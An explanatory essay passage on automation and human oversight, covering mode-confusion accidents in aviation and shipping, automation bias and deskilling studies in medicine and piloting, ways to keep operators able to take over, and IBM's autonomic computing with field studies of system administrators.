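The New Zealand navy lost a ship in a more recent case of mode confusion. In October 2024, HMNZS Manawanui was surveying a reef off Samoa when it did not turn as its crew intended. They believed that its thruster controls had failed, but they had left the autopilot on, and it kept the ship heading towards land. The ship struck the reef and later sank, though all 75 people on board escaped.

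The navy's court of inquiry, which published its full report in 2025, also found weaknesses in training, planning and supervision. The crew's error resembles the probable one at Strasbourg more than 30 years earlier. In both cases, a machine correctly carried out a command in a mode that the people in charge seem not to have known was active.

### Questions that could have exposed the faults

Designers could have found each of these faults while allocating functions or predicting errors. For each fault, the table gives the most relevant step and a question they could have asked.

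| Accident | Step | Question |
|---|---|---|
| Strasbourg | List the credible errors at each selection | What if the pilot sets the right digits in the wrong mode, and what would reveal it? |
| Royal Majesty | Trace the feedback to each controller | How does the autopilot detect the loss of the satellite signal, and does its alarm use independent data? |
| Air France 447 | Make the automation fail in trials with trained crews | Can two co-pilots recognise the problem and keep control in the first minute? |
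| 737 MAX | Measure the time people need to respond | How do pilots respond when the fault sets off every alert that it would in flight? |
| Manawanui | Analyse the tasks again after the allocation | When the ship does not turn, what tells the crew that the autopilot still has authority over the steering? |

There is some evidence that people could have asked such questions in time. The NTSB concluded that a failure modes and effects analysis, which examines how each component could fail and with what effects, would probably have revealed the weaknesses in the Royal Majesty's bridge system.

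Before the Strasbourg accident, people in several places knew something about the danger, but nobody had put the information together. At least two very similar incidents had occurred in different countries, and the Ministry of Transport and Tourism's commission found that neither the manufacturers nor the certification authorities nor other airlines knew of them. At least one airline had forbidden its crews to use the angle mode because it did not want to pay for the extra training.

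### Accidents that automation has prevented

Automation has also had large benefits. A ground proximity warning system uses measurements such as speed and height to warn pilots that they are about to hit the ground. The FAA reports that US airliners flew into the ground while under control an average of 2.8 times a year in the five years before 1975. After airlines fitted the system, there were three such accidents between 1979 and 1989, or about 0.3 a year. Changes in air traffic procedures may explain some of the fall. But from January 1983 to April 1991, crews told a confidential reporting scheme about at least 35 cases in which they believed a warning had prevented an accident.

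Air Inter had not installed the warning system on the aircraft that crashed near Strasbourg. French rules did not require it, and the airline's trials in 1976 and 1977 had produced too many false alarms. The autopilot therefore probably helped to cause the error, and the crew had no warning system to give them a last chance to correct it. The autopilot carried out an action, while the warning system would have analysed information and left the action to the pilots.

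Accident rates by aircraft generation support the same conclusion. Airbus sorts jet airliners into four generations in its yearly accident statistics, from early jets to those whose computers stop pilots from exceeding safe limits. Each generation has had a lower rate of fatal accidents than the one before. Airbus credits the fourth with cutting fatal loss-of-control accidents by at least three-quarters compared with the third.

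Airbus sells fourth-generation aircraft, and the generations differ in more than automation. Newer jets also have better engines, and pilots have better training and weather information than they had in the 1960s. The categories can also mislead. The 737 MAX is classed as third-generation, so its two crashes, among the best-known automation accidents, count against the older technology, while Strasbourg and Air France 447 count against the newest. Still, such a large and consistent improvement would be difficult to explain if automation had made flying much more dangerous overall.

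### What accident reports cannot measure

For a 2013 study of flight path management, a group of US regulators, manufacturers, airlines and pilots examined 46 accidents and major incidents, 734 voluntary reports, and observations from more than 9,000 ordinary flights. According to a 2011 draft, pilots had trouble flying by hand or made mistakes with automated controls in more than 60 percent of the accidents and 30 percent of the major incidents.

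The figure combines two kinds of error. Mistakes with the automated controls are often caused by the automation. Automation may also cause poor manual flying if the pilot is out of practice, but pilots flew badly by hand before autopilots existed.

Even a precise share would not show whether automation raises or lowers the total number of accidents. The table illustrates this with invented accident counts per 10 million flights.

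| | No automation | Helpful automation | Harmful automation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accidents from older kinds of error | 20 | 4 | 16 |
| Accidents from automation-induced error | 0 | 4 | 16 |
| Total | 20 | 8 | 32 |
| Automation-induced share | 0% | 50% | 50% |

An investigator who read every accident report would find the same share of automation-induced accidents in the last two columns, although one system cut accidents by 60 percent and the other raised them by 60 percent. The accidents that automation prevents produce no reports. As the older kinds of accident disappear, automation-induced accidents make up a growing share of those that remain, even if they don't become more common.

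Fatal airline accidents are now so rare that comparing rates is also difficult. The airlines' trade association, IATA, counted seven in 40.6 million flights in 2024, or about one in 5.8 million. One or two crashes can change a year's rate considerably, and few crashes will have much to do with automation.

Accident rates don't show how often people make errors, because somebody catches most errors before they cause harm. A new cockpit could lead pilots to make more errors and still have a lower accident rate if it made each error easier to correct. To find out whether it reduced errors, researchers would have to count them on ordinary flights, including the ones that crews corrected, and compare them with errors on similar flights with less automation. The 2013 study's observations provide the errors on ordinary flights, but the comparison is hard to make because hardly any airliners without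 extensive automation are still flying.

Voluntary reports are also incomplete. The Strasbourg commission learned of incidents that crews had not thought worth reporting. It judged that only one of the sources it consulted could reliably provide enough detail to analyse incidents of this kind. This source was one airline's routine examination of its flight recorders, in which software picked out unusual events and specialists investigated them. The airline kept the results private to protect a delicate internal agreement.

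### Can the remedies make things worse?

Hollnagel and Dekker (2024) argue in *The ironies of 'human factors'* that the obvious remedies for these accidents (more training, stricter procedures, better displays and more automation) can each enlarge the problem they are meant to solve. In their view, the field has treated people as unreliable machine parts since Fitts, and has therefore tried to make their work less variable. But real work always differs from what designers and procedure writers imagined. People make up the difference by adapting, so a remedy that suppresses variation also suppresses the adaptation that keeps the system running.

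They argue that written procedures may not fit an unusual situation, in which breaking the rules can be safer than following them, and that training people only in what the task requires also leaves them unprepared for such situations. On design, they cite a study of operating theatres with a new patient monitoring system. Before each operation, staff had to relabel channels and rearrange the display to make it usable, and staff came to call the result the "normal" screen.

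A computer program has a fixed set of states and accepts a fixed set of inputs. In each state, a recognised input leads to a defined next state and output. If a person does something outside this set, the program may do nothing, go to a default state, or process the input incorrectly and enter a state that nobody anticipated. To prevent this, the designer has to assume that people will interpret the display in one of a few expected ways, which amounts to treating them as programs too. At Strasbourg, for instance, the autopilot accepted "33" as a valid input, and nothing in the command indicated that the pilot probably meant something else.

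Hollnagel and Dekker also discuss the 737 MAX, pointing out that Boeing had intended MCAS to smooth out differences from earlier models and had insisted that pilots changing from those models needed no training. The pilots therefore had no chance to develop the skills that might have saved them. This is a good criticism of Boeing, but it supports training, one of the remedies they call ironic. The crews needed more training and an accurate description of the machine.

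The paper gives examples of remedies that failed or had side effects, but it does not compare them with remedies that worked. For example, adding two zeros to a display window made one dangerous confusion less likely without restricting what a skilled pilot could do, and the introduction of ground proximity warnings coincided with a roughly tenfold fall in one type of accident. Departing from training or orders can also contribute to accidents. The pilot of Air France 447 departed from what his training required, and the Royal Majesty's second officer departed from the master's standing orders, but neither departure filled a gap in the design.

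Hollnagel and Dekker still recommend keeping variation within acceptable limits, by finding out why people work as they do. One question they have used in their research is "What is the stupidest thing we're asking you to do" to get a system to work. An analyst could ask this while drawing up a task table, so the proposal is more an improvement to ordinary task analysis than a replacement for it. The question would probably have uncovered the relabelling in the operating theatre. It would have been less useful for MCAS, because no pilot could have complained about a program whose existence Boeing had not disclosed.

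## Keeping people able to monitor and take over

The crew of the Royal Majesty failed to monitor the automation adequately, and the crew of Air France 447 failed to take over from it successfully. Monitoring a machine and taking over from it require different abilities, and automation may weaken either. Accident reports rarely prove that it did, because nobody knows how well the same people would have coped without the machine. Experiments can compare how people perform with and without automation.

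### Missing the machine's mistakes

Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh (1993), in *Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'*, had 40 people fly a simulated aircraft on a personal computer for four half-hour sessions. Participants did a tracking task by hand and managed the fuel while an automated routine monitored for malfunctions, and they had to catch the malfunctions it missed. The routine's reliability stayed constant for some participants, at either a high or a low level, and alternated between low and high every ten minutes for the others.

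After about 20 minutes, people using automation of constant reliability were substantially worse at detecting its failures. When monitoring was their only task, people detected failures very efficiently, whether or not the reliability varied. The main weakness of this evidence is that missed failures do not prove people checked too little. Someone with three tasks has to neglect something, and may sensibly neglect the one that a machine is also doing. The simulated automation also failed repeatedly, whereas a power station operator may wait years for a failure.

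Recent trials have given professionals wrong advice from automation to test for automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's recommendation despite evidence against it. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026), a review of AI in medical diagnosis, describes a study in which Dratsch and colleagues showed 27 radiologists 50 mammograms with suggested ratings that supposedly came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were right, which built trust. Of the other 40, 12 were wrong.

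| Radiologists' experience | Correct ratings when the suggestion was right | Correct ratings when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

The researchers made up the suggestions, which were wrong far more often than those of systems in clinical use, and no patient depended on the answers. The experiment therefore shows that experts can follow bad advice, but not how often they do so in a clinic. In *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates*, a higher level of training protected radiology residents much more strongly (an odds ratio of 0.09). But the study included only 20 residents, who judged written cases instead of images.

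A machine can also mislead people by giving no warning. Ten breast-screening readers from Britain's National Health Service examined 60 cases with and without AI prompts. For cancers the AI had missed, the readers' median detection rate fell from 71 percent without prompts to 39 percent with them. The study was small, and the researchers had deliberately chosen a set of cases with many AI errors.

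Training people about AI may not be enough to stop them from being misled by its errors. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* describes a randomised trial with 44 physicians who had all taken a 20-hour course on AI and could choose whether to consult a language model. Physicians offered advice with deliberate errors in three of six cases reasoned less accurately than those offered the model's normal answers. Because all the physicians were trained, the trial did not test whether untrained physicians would have done worse. An earlier review, *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, concluded that neither training nor instructions can prevent automation bias.

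Some of this bias also occurs with human advice. In another experiment that Sánchez describes, wrong advice reduced physicians' accuracy about equally whether they thought it came from an AI or a human expert. Good advice also helps. In a Swedish trial of 105,934 women, AI-supported reading found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.0 for standard reading by two people. Automation bias is a reason to look for the machine's errors, but not evidence that people would do better alone.

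### Losing the skill to take over

In *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit*, Casner, Geven and colleagues (2014) tested 16 airline pilots in a Boeing 747 simulator. The pilots averaged nearly 18,000 flying hours, but only two said they at least sometimes practised with both the autopilot and the flight director, a display that shows pilots how to steer, turned off. Flying this way in the simulator, the 16 pilots still steered well, going off course on only one of 48 assigned courses during the arrival.

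The pilots had much more trouble keeping track of the flight. None of them practised navigating without the flight management computer, which follows the route and displays the aircraft's position. The table shows how many made a significant error when they had to use older radio equipment instead.

| Navigation task | Pilots who made an error |
|---|---|
| Tune the equipment | 1 of 16 |
| Reach the radio station | 1 of 16 |
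| Set the final approach course | 4 of 16 |
| Stay above the minimum height | 3 of 16 |
| Identify the point for abandoning the approach | 7 of 16 |
| Fly the correct heading afterwards | 6 of 16 |

Nearly all the pilots remembered how to work the equipment. The serious errors occurred when they did not consult the chart, work out where they were and decide what came next.

Casner and colleagues also blocked the simulated airspeed sensors, much as ice had probably done on Air France 447. Every pilot said something was wrong, but 15 of the 16 triggered the warning of an approaching stall. Half the pilots triggered it between 4 and 13 times.

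Pilots whose minds wandered more often made more navigation errors (a correlation of 0.56). Casner and colleagues suggest that pilots keep their skills if they follow what the automation is doing, and lose them if they think about something else. But less capable pilots might be more prone to distraction. The experiment's main weakness is that nobody had tested these pilots before their years with automation, so it cannot show how much skill they had lost.

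Two studies of colonoscopy do have a measurement from before the automation. In a colonoscopy, a doctor searches the bowel with a camera for growths that could become cancer, and AI can mark suspicious areas on the screen. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) studied doctors at four Polish centres who used AI for some patients and not for others. *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) followed Norwegian doctors before they had AI, while they used it and after the researchers took it away. The table compares only the colonoscopies without AI.

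| | Poland | Norway, experienced | Norway, inexperienced |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doctors | 19 | 6 | 7 |
| Colonoscopies without AI | 1,443 | 2,120 | 1,154 |
| What counted as a success | An adenoma, a growth that can become cancer | A polyp of at least 5 mm | A polyp of at least 5 mm |
| Success rate before AI | 28.4% | 28.3% | 31.9% |
| Success rate later | 22.4%, while AI was in use for other patients | 27.2%, after AI was gone | 36.3%, after AI was gone |

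The Polish rate fell by 6 percentage points, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 1.6 to 10.5. Neither Norwegian change was statistically significant. The main weakness of the Polish study is that the researchers compared two three-month periods without assigning patients at random, so a change in the patients could explain the fall. Chance may also have exaggerated it. The researchers told The Hospitalist that the fall was larger in centres with higher starting rates, and a centre whose rate was unusually high by chance in the first period would tend to drop back anyway.

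Pedersen and colleagues suggest that the loss of skill may disappear once the AI is gone, but there are other possible explanations for their results. Their measure ignored the smallest polyps, which might be the ones a doctor who relies on AI is most likely to miss. The AI also did not improve the experienced Norwegian doctors' results, so they may never have come to rely on it. Even a temporary loss would matter for takeovers, because an operator has to take over from a machine that was working until a moment ago. The Polish doctors were closer to that situation than the Norwegians.

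Some people may never acquire the skills they need to take over. Trifonov and Levit (2026), in *The generative paradox*, cite an experiment by Shen and Tamkin in which programmers learned an unfamiliar software library. On average, those who had AI assistance later understood the library's concepts less well and were worse at reading and debugging code. Those who engaged more actively with the AI learned more, but they chose how to use it, so they may have been better learners to begin with. The experiment tested what beginners learned, so it cannot show whether experienced programmers lose skills they already have.

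### Removing the need for a takeover

The surest countermeasure is to design a system that nobody has to take over. Bainbridge recommended automatic shutdown wherever stopping is simple and cheap. For systems that cannot just stop, such as an aircraft in flight, her advice depended on the time available. If a failure develops within seconds, the automatic response has to be reliable, whatever it costs. If no such response is possible and the consequences would be unacceptable, the process should not be built. If the operator has several minutes to work out what is happening, manual shutdown is reasonable. When the time available is between these extremes, operators can gain time with responses they have practised until they are almost automatic.

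Reactor designers can go further by relying on inherent characteristics and passive features such as natural circulation. Physics and engineering tests support the case for these features, so it does not depend on how alert an operator is. But designers have to commit to these features early, since they are hard to add to a finished plant. Maintenance errors can still impair them, and *What Can the History of Function Allocation Tell Us* cites a proposal to test how well a design withstands human failures. For a tube rupture, designers could ask what would happen if the crew did nothing for half an hour or isolated the wrong generator.

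### Making failures obvious and decisions easy to check

If people still have to take over, they need to know when. Bainbridge argued that automation should fail obviously instead of getting gradually worse, and that it should report unusual changes even while it is compensating for them. The pressuriser controller that hid a small leak, for example, could have warned the operators that it was adding more water than usual.

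The valve displays in the Halden simulator study support this advice, but people who notice a fault may still not check it against other instruments. When Casner and colleagues made one altimeter lag, all 16 pilots remarked on the problem, but five did not compare the lagging altimeter with the others, and all five strayed from their assigned altitude. A good warning should therefore direct people to an independent reading. However, this would add another alarm to a control room that may already have too many.

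Some failures are invisible to any single user. Hundreds of US hospitals used a commercial program to predict sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, before anyone tested it independently. A study of 38,455 hospital stays found that the program missed two-thirds of cases and that about 88 percent of its alerts were false. Clinicians saw the alerts one patient at a time, so they couldn't tell how often the program was wrong. To detect such failures, someone has to audit the records, which takes staff time and requires access to the eventual outcomes.

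Designers can also show what the machine is doing and why. Bainbridge suggested displaying target values beside actual ones. She argued that if operators have to check the computer's decisions in detail, the computer must make them by a method and at a speed that people can follow, even if another method is technically more efficient. Checking also takes effort, and she cites a study in which computer assistance made performance worse because operators still made the decisions themselves and then had to check the computer's.

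Explanations written by an AI system are a weaker safeguard. According to *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, they do not consistently reduce automation bias and sometimes increase trust in wrong recommendations. Sánchez adds that many such explanations only approximate how the system reached its answer.

Evidence that people can check quickly may work better than a written justification. A doctor can check a box around a possible polyp by looking at that spot, but has to repeat much of the reasoning to check a full diagnosis. Sánchez suggests this may explain why 50 physicians in a trial scored 76 percent on difficult cases with GPT-4 and 74 percent without it, although GPT-4 alone scored 92 percent. The trial did not test that explanation, but the explanation is still a reason for a diagnostic display to show each generator's water level and radiation reading beside the computer's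 answer, instead of a paragraph defending the answer.

### Test cases, practice and simulators

Airport security screeners seldom see a real weapon, so the screening software sometimes adds a picture of one to the X-ray of a harmless bag and then displays a message that it was a test. Screeners therefore see weapon images more often, and the software records how many of the added ones they catch. The experiment by Parasuraman and colleagues gives this method some indirect support, since people detected more failures when the automation's reliability varied.

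Bainbridge thought computers should not be made to fail more often on purpose, because operators would stop trusting them. Her objection applies less to baggage screening, where the software inserts a false weapon into the X-ray image while the machine keeps working properly. The equivalent for a diagnostic computer would be a false diagnosis, which would be dangerous in a working control room. A plant could instead give operators recorded cases on a separate screen during quiet shifts. This takes time, and if the tests look too much like real work, an operator may dismiss a real emergency as a test.

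To maintain operators' manual skills, Bainbridge proposed letting them control the process by hand for a short period in each shift. Some operators may already want to do this. Bainbridge knew of one automated plant where managers had to be present at night because the operators would otherwise switch it to manual.

Practice has to exercise the skill it is meant to preserve. Eleven of the 16 pilots at least sometimes flew with the autopilot off but the flight director on. Casner and colleagues thought this probably did too little to keep their instrument scanning sharp, because the flight director had already calculated how to steer. Mental skills such as navigation and diagnosis also need more frequent practice than steering does. US rules reflect this difference. Pilots who haven't flown for almost two years can still fly by visual rules without passengers, but they lose the right to fly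 by instruments after six months.

Repetition alone may not be enough to maintain skill. The Polish doctors performed an average of 34 colonoscopies each without AI in the three months after it was introduced, and their detection rate still fell. Doctors usually don't find out right away when they miss a growth, so practice sessions may need a second person, or a later check by the AI, to reveal the misses.

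Practising without AI on real patients can also harm them. In a trial with 685 patients, AI raised the share of colonoscopies that found an adenoma from 40.4 to 54.8 percent. At those rates, doctors would find adenomas in about 14 fewer patients for every 100 colonoscopies they did without AI to stay in practice. The difference could be close to zero for doctors like the experienced Norwegians, whom AI did not help.

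Simulators avoid this harm, and they are the only way to practise for emergencies that operators may never face. MITRE's *The Doing* (2021), a review of research on keeping skills, points out that soldiers must also stay prepared for tasks that some will never perform for real. Bainbridge thought a very simple simulator could teach how a process behaves, and pictures of a control panel could teach people to recognise some steady faults. Recognising a fault from changes over time requires a moving simulation, and learning to react quickly and accurately requires an expensive, realistic one. Nobody can simulate an unknown fault, so she recommended teaching general strategies and using events known to the trainer but not the trainee.

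In Casner and colleagues' study, pilots who said they had practised with puzzling instrument readings in training did no better than the others in the three instrument failures. The researchers suspect that airlines rehearse a few familiar failures. The cost of simulator training includes the crew's time away from work as well as the equipment. Bainbridge thought that the systems that least often need a person might require the most training, so training for them may cost the most.

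### Which skills to keep

This expense raises the question of whether people should stay skilled at tasks that machines now do better. Trifonov and Levit propose treating the ability people retain as an outcome of an allocation, alongside the quality of their joint work with machines. They call this developmental function allocation. Before the work begins, a designer identifies the tasks that matter for a person's future ability, such as diagnosing why a program failed. The person attempts these before the AI supplies an answer. Later, somebody tests what the person can do without equivalent help.

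In a plant, the operators might name the leaking generator before seeing the computer's diagnosis. This would give them some practice in routine drills, but in an emergency it could take up minutes they need. Trifonov and Levit accept that safety or lack of time can justify giving the answer directly.

Trifonov and Levit also consider the supply of experts, which they suggest grows with practice and shrinks with disuse and departures. Bainbridge had a similar worry in 1983, when many automated plants depended on people who had learned to run them by hand and whose successors would not have that experience. Trifonov and Levit's position paper is mainly about education. It includes no trial of the method, and they present their idea about the supply of experts as a hypothesis.

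One argument for letting doctors' skills decline is that the average patient may still benefit. In a trial with 1,058 patients, AI raised the detection of adenomas by 8.8 percentage points. If it also permanently lowered detection without AI by 6 points, the drop seen in Poland, and were available for 99 percent of patients, the average gain would be 0.99 × 8.8 − 0.01 × 6, or about 8.7 points. AI would raise average detection as long as at least 41 percent of patients received it. This estimate combines results from different countries and assumes that doctors who lose skill still perform as well with AI.

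The calculation is less reassuring where one failure can be catastrophic. An airline could accept a small loss of pilot skill in ordinary flight, but the autopilot is likely to disconnect when the instruments disagree and flying is hardest. An average over all flights would hide how much the lost skill matters in those moments.

People therefore have the strongest reason to keep a skill if they will need it at short notice after a failure, or if they cannot judge the machine's work without it. Relying on a specialist may not help, because a supervisor who takes over also needs practice, as Bainbridge pointed out. Other skills can be dropped. Trifonov and Levit do not want to preserve manual work for its own sake, and they see little harm in delegating routine calculation when it is not the skill that needs to be kept. An airline whose aircraft no longer use the old radio equipment could stop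 teaching pilots to tune it, but the pilots would still need to know where they are and what comes next.

### Signs that an operator can no longer take over

People's confidence is a poor guide to their ability. Trifonov and Levit cite two studies of logical reasoning, with 698 participants, in which AI improved people's accuracy but they greatly overestimated how well they had done. The table lists signs that an organisation can measure instead.

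| Warning sign | How to measure it |
|---|---|
| Operators hardly ever disagree with the machine | Compare how often they override it with how often an audit finds it wrong |
| They accept wrong answers | Include wrong diagnoses in simulator sessions and count how many they catch |
| They perform worse without the machine | Test them without it before it arrives and regularly afterwards |
| They lose track of the process | Pause a simulation and ask what is happening and what should come next |
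| They notice a fault but do not investigate | Record whether they check an independent instrument |
| They recover too slowly | Make the automation fail and compare their recovery time with the time available |
| Few people could train a successor | Count those who can do the work alone, and the trainees who reach that standard |

Sánchez proposes override rates and tests without AI as safety indicators, but says that researchers still need to validate them. A low override rate may only mean that the machine is usually right, so it needs to be compared with the error rate from the audit. If the audit finds that a diagnostic computer is wrong in 5 percent of cases and operators override it in 1 percent, they are accepting at least four-fifths of its errors.

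Small tests can give false reassurance. An operator who catches all 20 wrong diagnoses in a test could still miss up to about 14 percent of them in the long run, at 95 percent confidence. Averages can also hide individual problems. Among the six experienced Norwegian doctors, three had lower detection rates after the AI was removed and three had higher ones, although some of this variation was probably due to chance. An organisation should therefore test each operator repeatedly and look for a trend.

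The recovery time test matters most because it covers the whole takeover. If a crew repeatedly needs 20 minutes to recover from a wrong diagnosis but has only 15, analysts should stop counting that crew as a backup in the safety analysis. The plant's managers then have to restore the crew members' skills, give them more time, or find a way to keep the plant safe without them.

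## Self-configuring computer systems and the errors they were meant to remove

Around 2000, computer companies feared that large systems were becoming too complicated for even skilled administrators to install, adjust and repair. They proposed reducing the need for administrators by letting the systems configure themselves.

### How often people got the settings wrong

Oppenheimer, Ganapathi and Patterson (2003), in *Why Do Internet Services Fail, and What Can Be Done About It?*, analysed 138 failures at three large internet services, using three months to a year of records from each. They counted failures that could keep users from using part of the service or that made the service much slower. They attributed each failure to the first component that failed, and treated operators as components.

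Operator error was the leading cause of failure at two of the three services. At the third, network problems caused 76 percent of failures. At all three, more than half of the operator errors that led to failures were configuration errors, meaning wrong settings. Most of these errors happened during routine work, such as upgrading software or adding machines.

Operator errors were no more frequent than hardware or software failures, but they often took longer to repair. At the two services that kept suitable records, 501 component failures led to only 96 service failures, largely because spare machines took over from broken ones. Spare machines gave less protection against a wrong configuration file, which often affected the whole service.

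The researchers lost some of their own evidence to this kind of error. A configuration problem had stopped the tape backup of one service's failure records for a year and a half. Staff gave the repair a low priority because a second machine held another copy. One night the disk with the main copy failed, and an operator who did not know about the failure wiped the second machine. Oppenheimer and colleagues classed both the wiping and the neglected backup as operator errors, but called them understandable. Automatic configuration might have kept the backup running, but the operator needed to know that the second machine held the last copy.

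Yin, Ma and colleagues (2011) looked more closely at the errors in *An Empirical Study on Configuration Errors in Commercial and Open Source Systems*. They sampled 546 errors that users had reported, 309 from a commercial storage system and the rest from four open-source programs. The table gives the range across the five systems.

| Finding | Share |
|---|---|
| Errors in setting a parameter, as opposed to incompatible or badly arranged components | 70.0–85.5% of all errors |
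| Values that broke a clear rule, such as a capital letter where the program accepts only lower case | 38.1–53.7% of parameter errors |
| Values that conflicted with one another | 12.2–29.7% of parameter errors |
| Errors involving settings outside the program itself | 21.7–57.3% of all errors |
| Errors for which the system identified the faulty setting | 7.2–15.5% of all errors |

In one example, a web program could hold 400 connections open to a database that accepted only 300, although each number was valid alone. A checking program can catch such conflicts if somebody specifies how the settings relate. But about half of the parameter errors were legal values that had the wrong effect, and a program can detect those only if it has some description of what the administrator wants.

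The sample contains only configuration errors, so it cannot show what share of all problems they cause. The slides by Yin and colleagues separately report that configuration accounted for 31 percent of customer-reported issues, hardware failures for 20 percent, and software bugs for 15 percent. *An HCI View of Configuration Problems* (2016) reports that configuration accounted for 27 percent of support cases at a large US storage company. Both configuration figures leave out errors that administrators fixed without asking for help.

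Recent studies still rank configuration among the main causes of cloud failures. *Cloud Uptime Archive* (2025) classified the causes that Microsoft's Azure and Google Cloud gave in their own failure reports, and found that configuration errors caused most outages. It excluded Amazon, which gave a cause for only 2.1 percent of its events. In *An Empirical Study of Production Incidents in Generative AI Cloud Services* (2025), configuration problems accounted for 24.5 percent of incidents. Only about half of these were plain operator errors. Operators' wrong settings made up 13.1 percentage points, incompatible updates 6.4, and missing or overly rigid settings 5.0.

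For data centres in general, Uptime Institute's *Annual outage analysis 2026* (2026) suggests that outages per site have declined for five years in a row, though the improvement has slowed. Uptime Institute also identifies failure to follow established procedures as the leading cause of outages related to human error.

These figures don't establish a trend, because they count different things: failures that users could notice, requests for support, and incidents that companies chose to explain. None of them is an error rate. If a company starts making ten times as many changes and five times as many errors, it has halved its error rate, but its outage reports will look worse.

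### IBM's plan

Paul Horn, who ran research at IBM, proposed autonomic computing in March 2001. He named it after the autonomic nervous system, which controls heart rate and body temperature without conscious effort. IBM published a manifesto that October, warning that complexity had become the main obstacle to progress in the industry.

Sterritt and Hinchey, in *Why Computer-Based Systems Should be Autonomic*, collected some of the estimates that supporters used. One was that operators caused up to 40 percent of outages, and another was that companies spent a third to half of the total cost of their systems preparing for or recovering from failures. Sterritt and Hinchey took these numbers from other publications and did not define an outage, so the numbers are weaker evidence than the count by Oppenheimer and colleagues.

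Two IBM researchers, Kephart and Chess (2003), proposed the design in *The Vision of Autonomic Computing*. They wanted systems to configure themselves, improve their own performance, repair faults and defend themselves against attacks. In their example, an accounting system installs five new software modules. Minutes later, automatic tests find wrong output from three of them, and the system goes back to the old version. A diagnostic program then uses the logs and a map of the modules' dependencies to trace the errors to one module. It sends a report to a human programmer, who fixes the module.

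Each component, such as a server or a database, has a control program called an autonomic manager. The manager monitors the component, analyses the measurements, plans a change and executes it, then starts again. All four steps draw on shared knowledge, such as records of past demand. The steps closely match the four stages of automation, but the manager performs all of them, and people write the policy it follows.

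Kephart (2005), in *Research Challenges of Autonomic Computing*, distinguishes three kinds of policy. An action policy specifies what to do under given conditions, such as adding a server when the existing ones are busy. A goal policy divides the system's states into desirable and undesirable ones, and leaves the system to find a way into a desirable state. A utility function rates how good each state is with a number, so the system can look for the best compromise between, for instance, speed and cost. Kephart favoured goals and utility functions, but admitted that people find utility functions difficult and awkward to write.

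### Adding servers when demand rises

Suppose a shop's website runs on eight servers, each of which can process 100 requests a second. The policy is a goal: the average response should take no more than 50 milliseconds. In a simple queueing model, the average response time in seconds is

1 / (100 − *r*),

where *r* is the number of requests that reach each server every second. At 640 requests a second in total, each server gets 80, and the average response takes 1/20 of a second, or exactly 50 milliseconds. Demand then rises to 720.

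| Step | What the autonomic manager does |
|---|---|
| Monitor | Measures 720 requests a second and an average response of 100 milliseconds |
| Analyse | Compares this with the policy and finds the response too slow |
| Plan | Calculates from the model that nine servers would get 80 requests each and respond in 50 milliseconds |
| Execute | Starts a ninth server, installs the shop's software and sends it a share of the requests |

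No administrator had to notice the problem or type a command, so nobody could mistype one. But people still have four jobs.

In *Autonomic Computing* (2007), Fink and Frincke imagine a shop whose system buys internet capacity automatically. Its policy is to spend as little as possible while covering the peak predicted from the previous seven days' demand. The policy doesn't account for holidays, so the shop could run short of capacity when the holiday rush begins.

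**Supplying the model.** If a software update cuts each server's capacity from 100 requests a second to 90, the old model still predicts a response time of 50 milliseconds with nine servers. The actual response time is 1/(90 − 80) of a second, or 100 milliseconds, and the shop needs eleven servers. The manager could learn the new capacity from its measurements, but Kephart warns that learning often involves trial and error, which a live service can seldom tolerate.

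Setting a limit, such as a maximum of 20 servers, would prevent an enormous bill if a measurement were faulty or malicious requests flooded the system.

**Handling exceptions.** There may be no spare servers. Or the delay may come from a database behind the servers, in which case adding servers would not help.

Even a simple policy needs revision. Kephart's example is a rule to update the operating system every four months. An administrator would postpone an update that might be incompatible with other software, or one that came due when the system was too busy to shut down. Somebody has to think of these exceptions in advance or add them after the rule causes trouble. Kephart and Chess expected autonomic systems to reduce human errors greatly, but also to magnify the consequences of any error people made in specifying the goals.

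### Watching administrators at work

Kephart's doubts about simple policies came partly from IBM colleagues who had observed administrators at work. Barrett, Maglio and colleagues followed database and web administrators at large US service centres and recorded nearly 200 hours of video (*Usable Autonomic Computing Systems*, 2004).

Much of the administrators' work was preparation. They might spend a week getting ready to run a handful of commands, because the systems that served customers could be offline only for short, scheduled periods. They rehearsed on several practice systems, the last of which was an exact copy of the real one.

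Rehearsals brought some errors to light. Christine, a database administrator, had to move some tables to a new place on the disk, which she had never done. Her colleague Mike had notes and scripts (files of commands) from the last time. They edited the scripts by hand for each practice system, and in the final rehearsal Christine accidentally deleted a semicolon. The script failed partway through. They wrongly believed it had created a faulty table, and tried one command after another to delete a table that did not exist. They needed more than an hour to return the system to its starting state.

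The semicolon was a slip. The longer delay came from a mistake about the state of the system, much like the mistaken beliefs on the bridge of the Royal Majesty. Software that wrote the script would have prevented the slip, but administrators would still have needed to understand the system clearly whenever that software failed.

Other errors came from doing several things at once. One administrator chose the wrong type of backup while discussing a related task. A group of administrators joked about a standing award for whoever had most recently typed a command into the wrong system. In three episodes of troubleshooting, administrators also spent about a quarter of their time on side problems that interrupted the work, such as finding the person who could give them access to a machine. An autonomic manager with the right permissions might remove some of these delays.

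From these observations and earlier research on automation, Barrett and colleagues worked out what administrators would need before they could trust automatic changes.

| What administrators need | Related observation |
|---|---|
| To rehearse a change on a realistic copy | They already did this for most changes to important systems |
| To undo a change, or to know beforehand that they cannot | Recovering from the missing semicolon took over an hour |
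| To test the effect on the whole system, including with tests of their own | Problems usually arose where components met |
| To find out what the system is doing, why, and what it will do next, in as much detail as necessary | A simple diagram could have saved hours of searching for a wrong firewall setting |
| To see recommendations before allowing automatic action | Some distrusted graphical tools, which could show out-of-date information |

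The fourth need is the hardest to meet. Even before autonomic computing, no administrator understood all of a large system. One told the researchers that if running the system required understanding all of it, "we are lost". Barrett and colleagues therefore wanted administrators to have a simple picture of the system during normal operation and a quick way to reach the details when something went wrong. Asking them to monitor everything would have defeated the purpose of automating the system.

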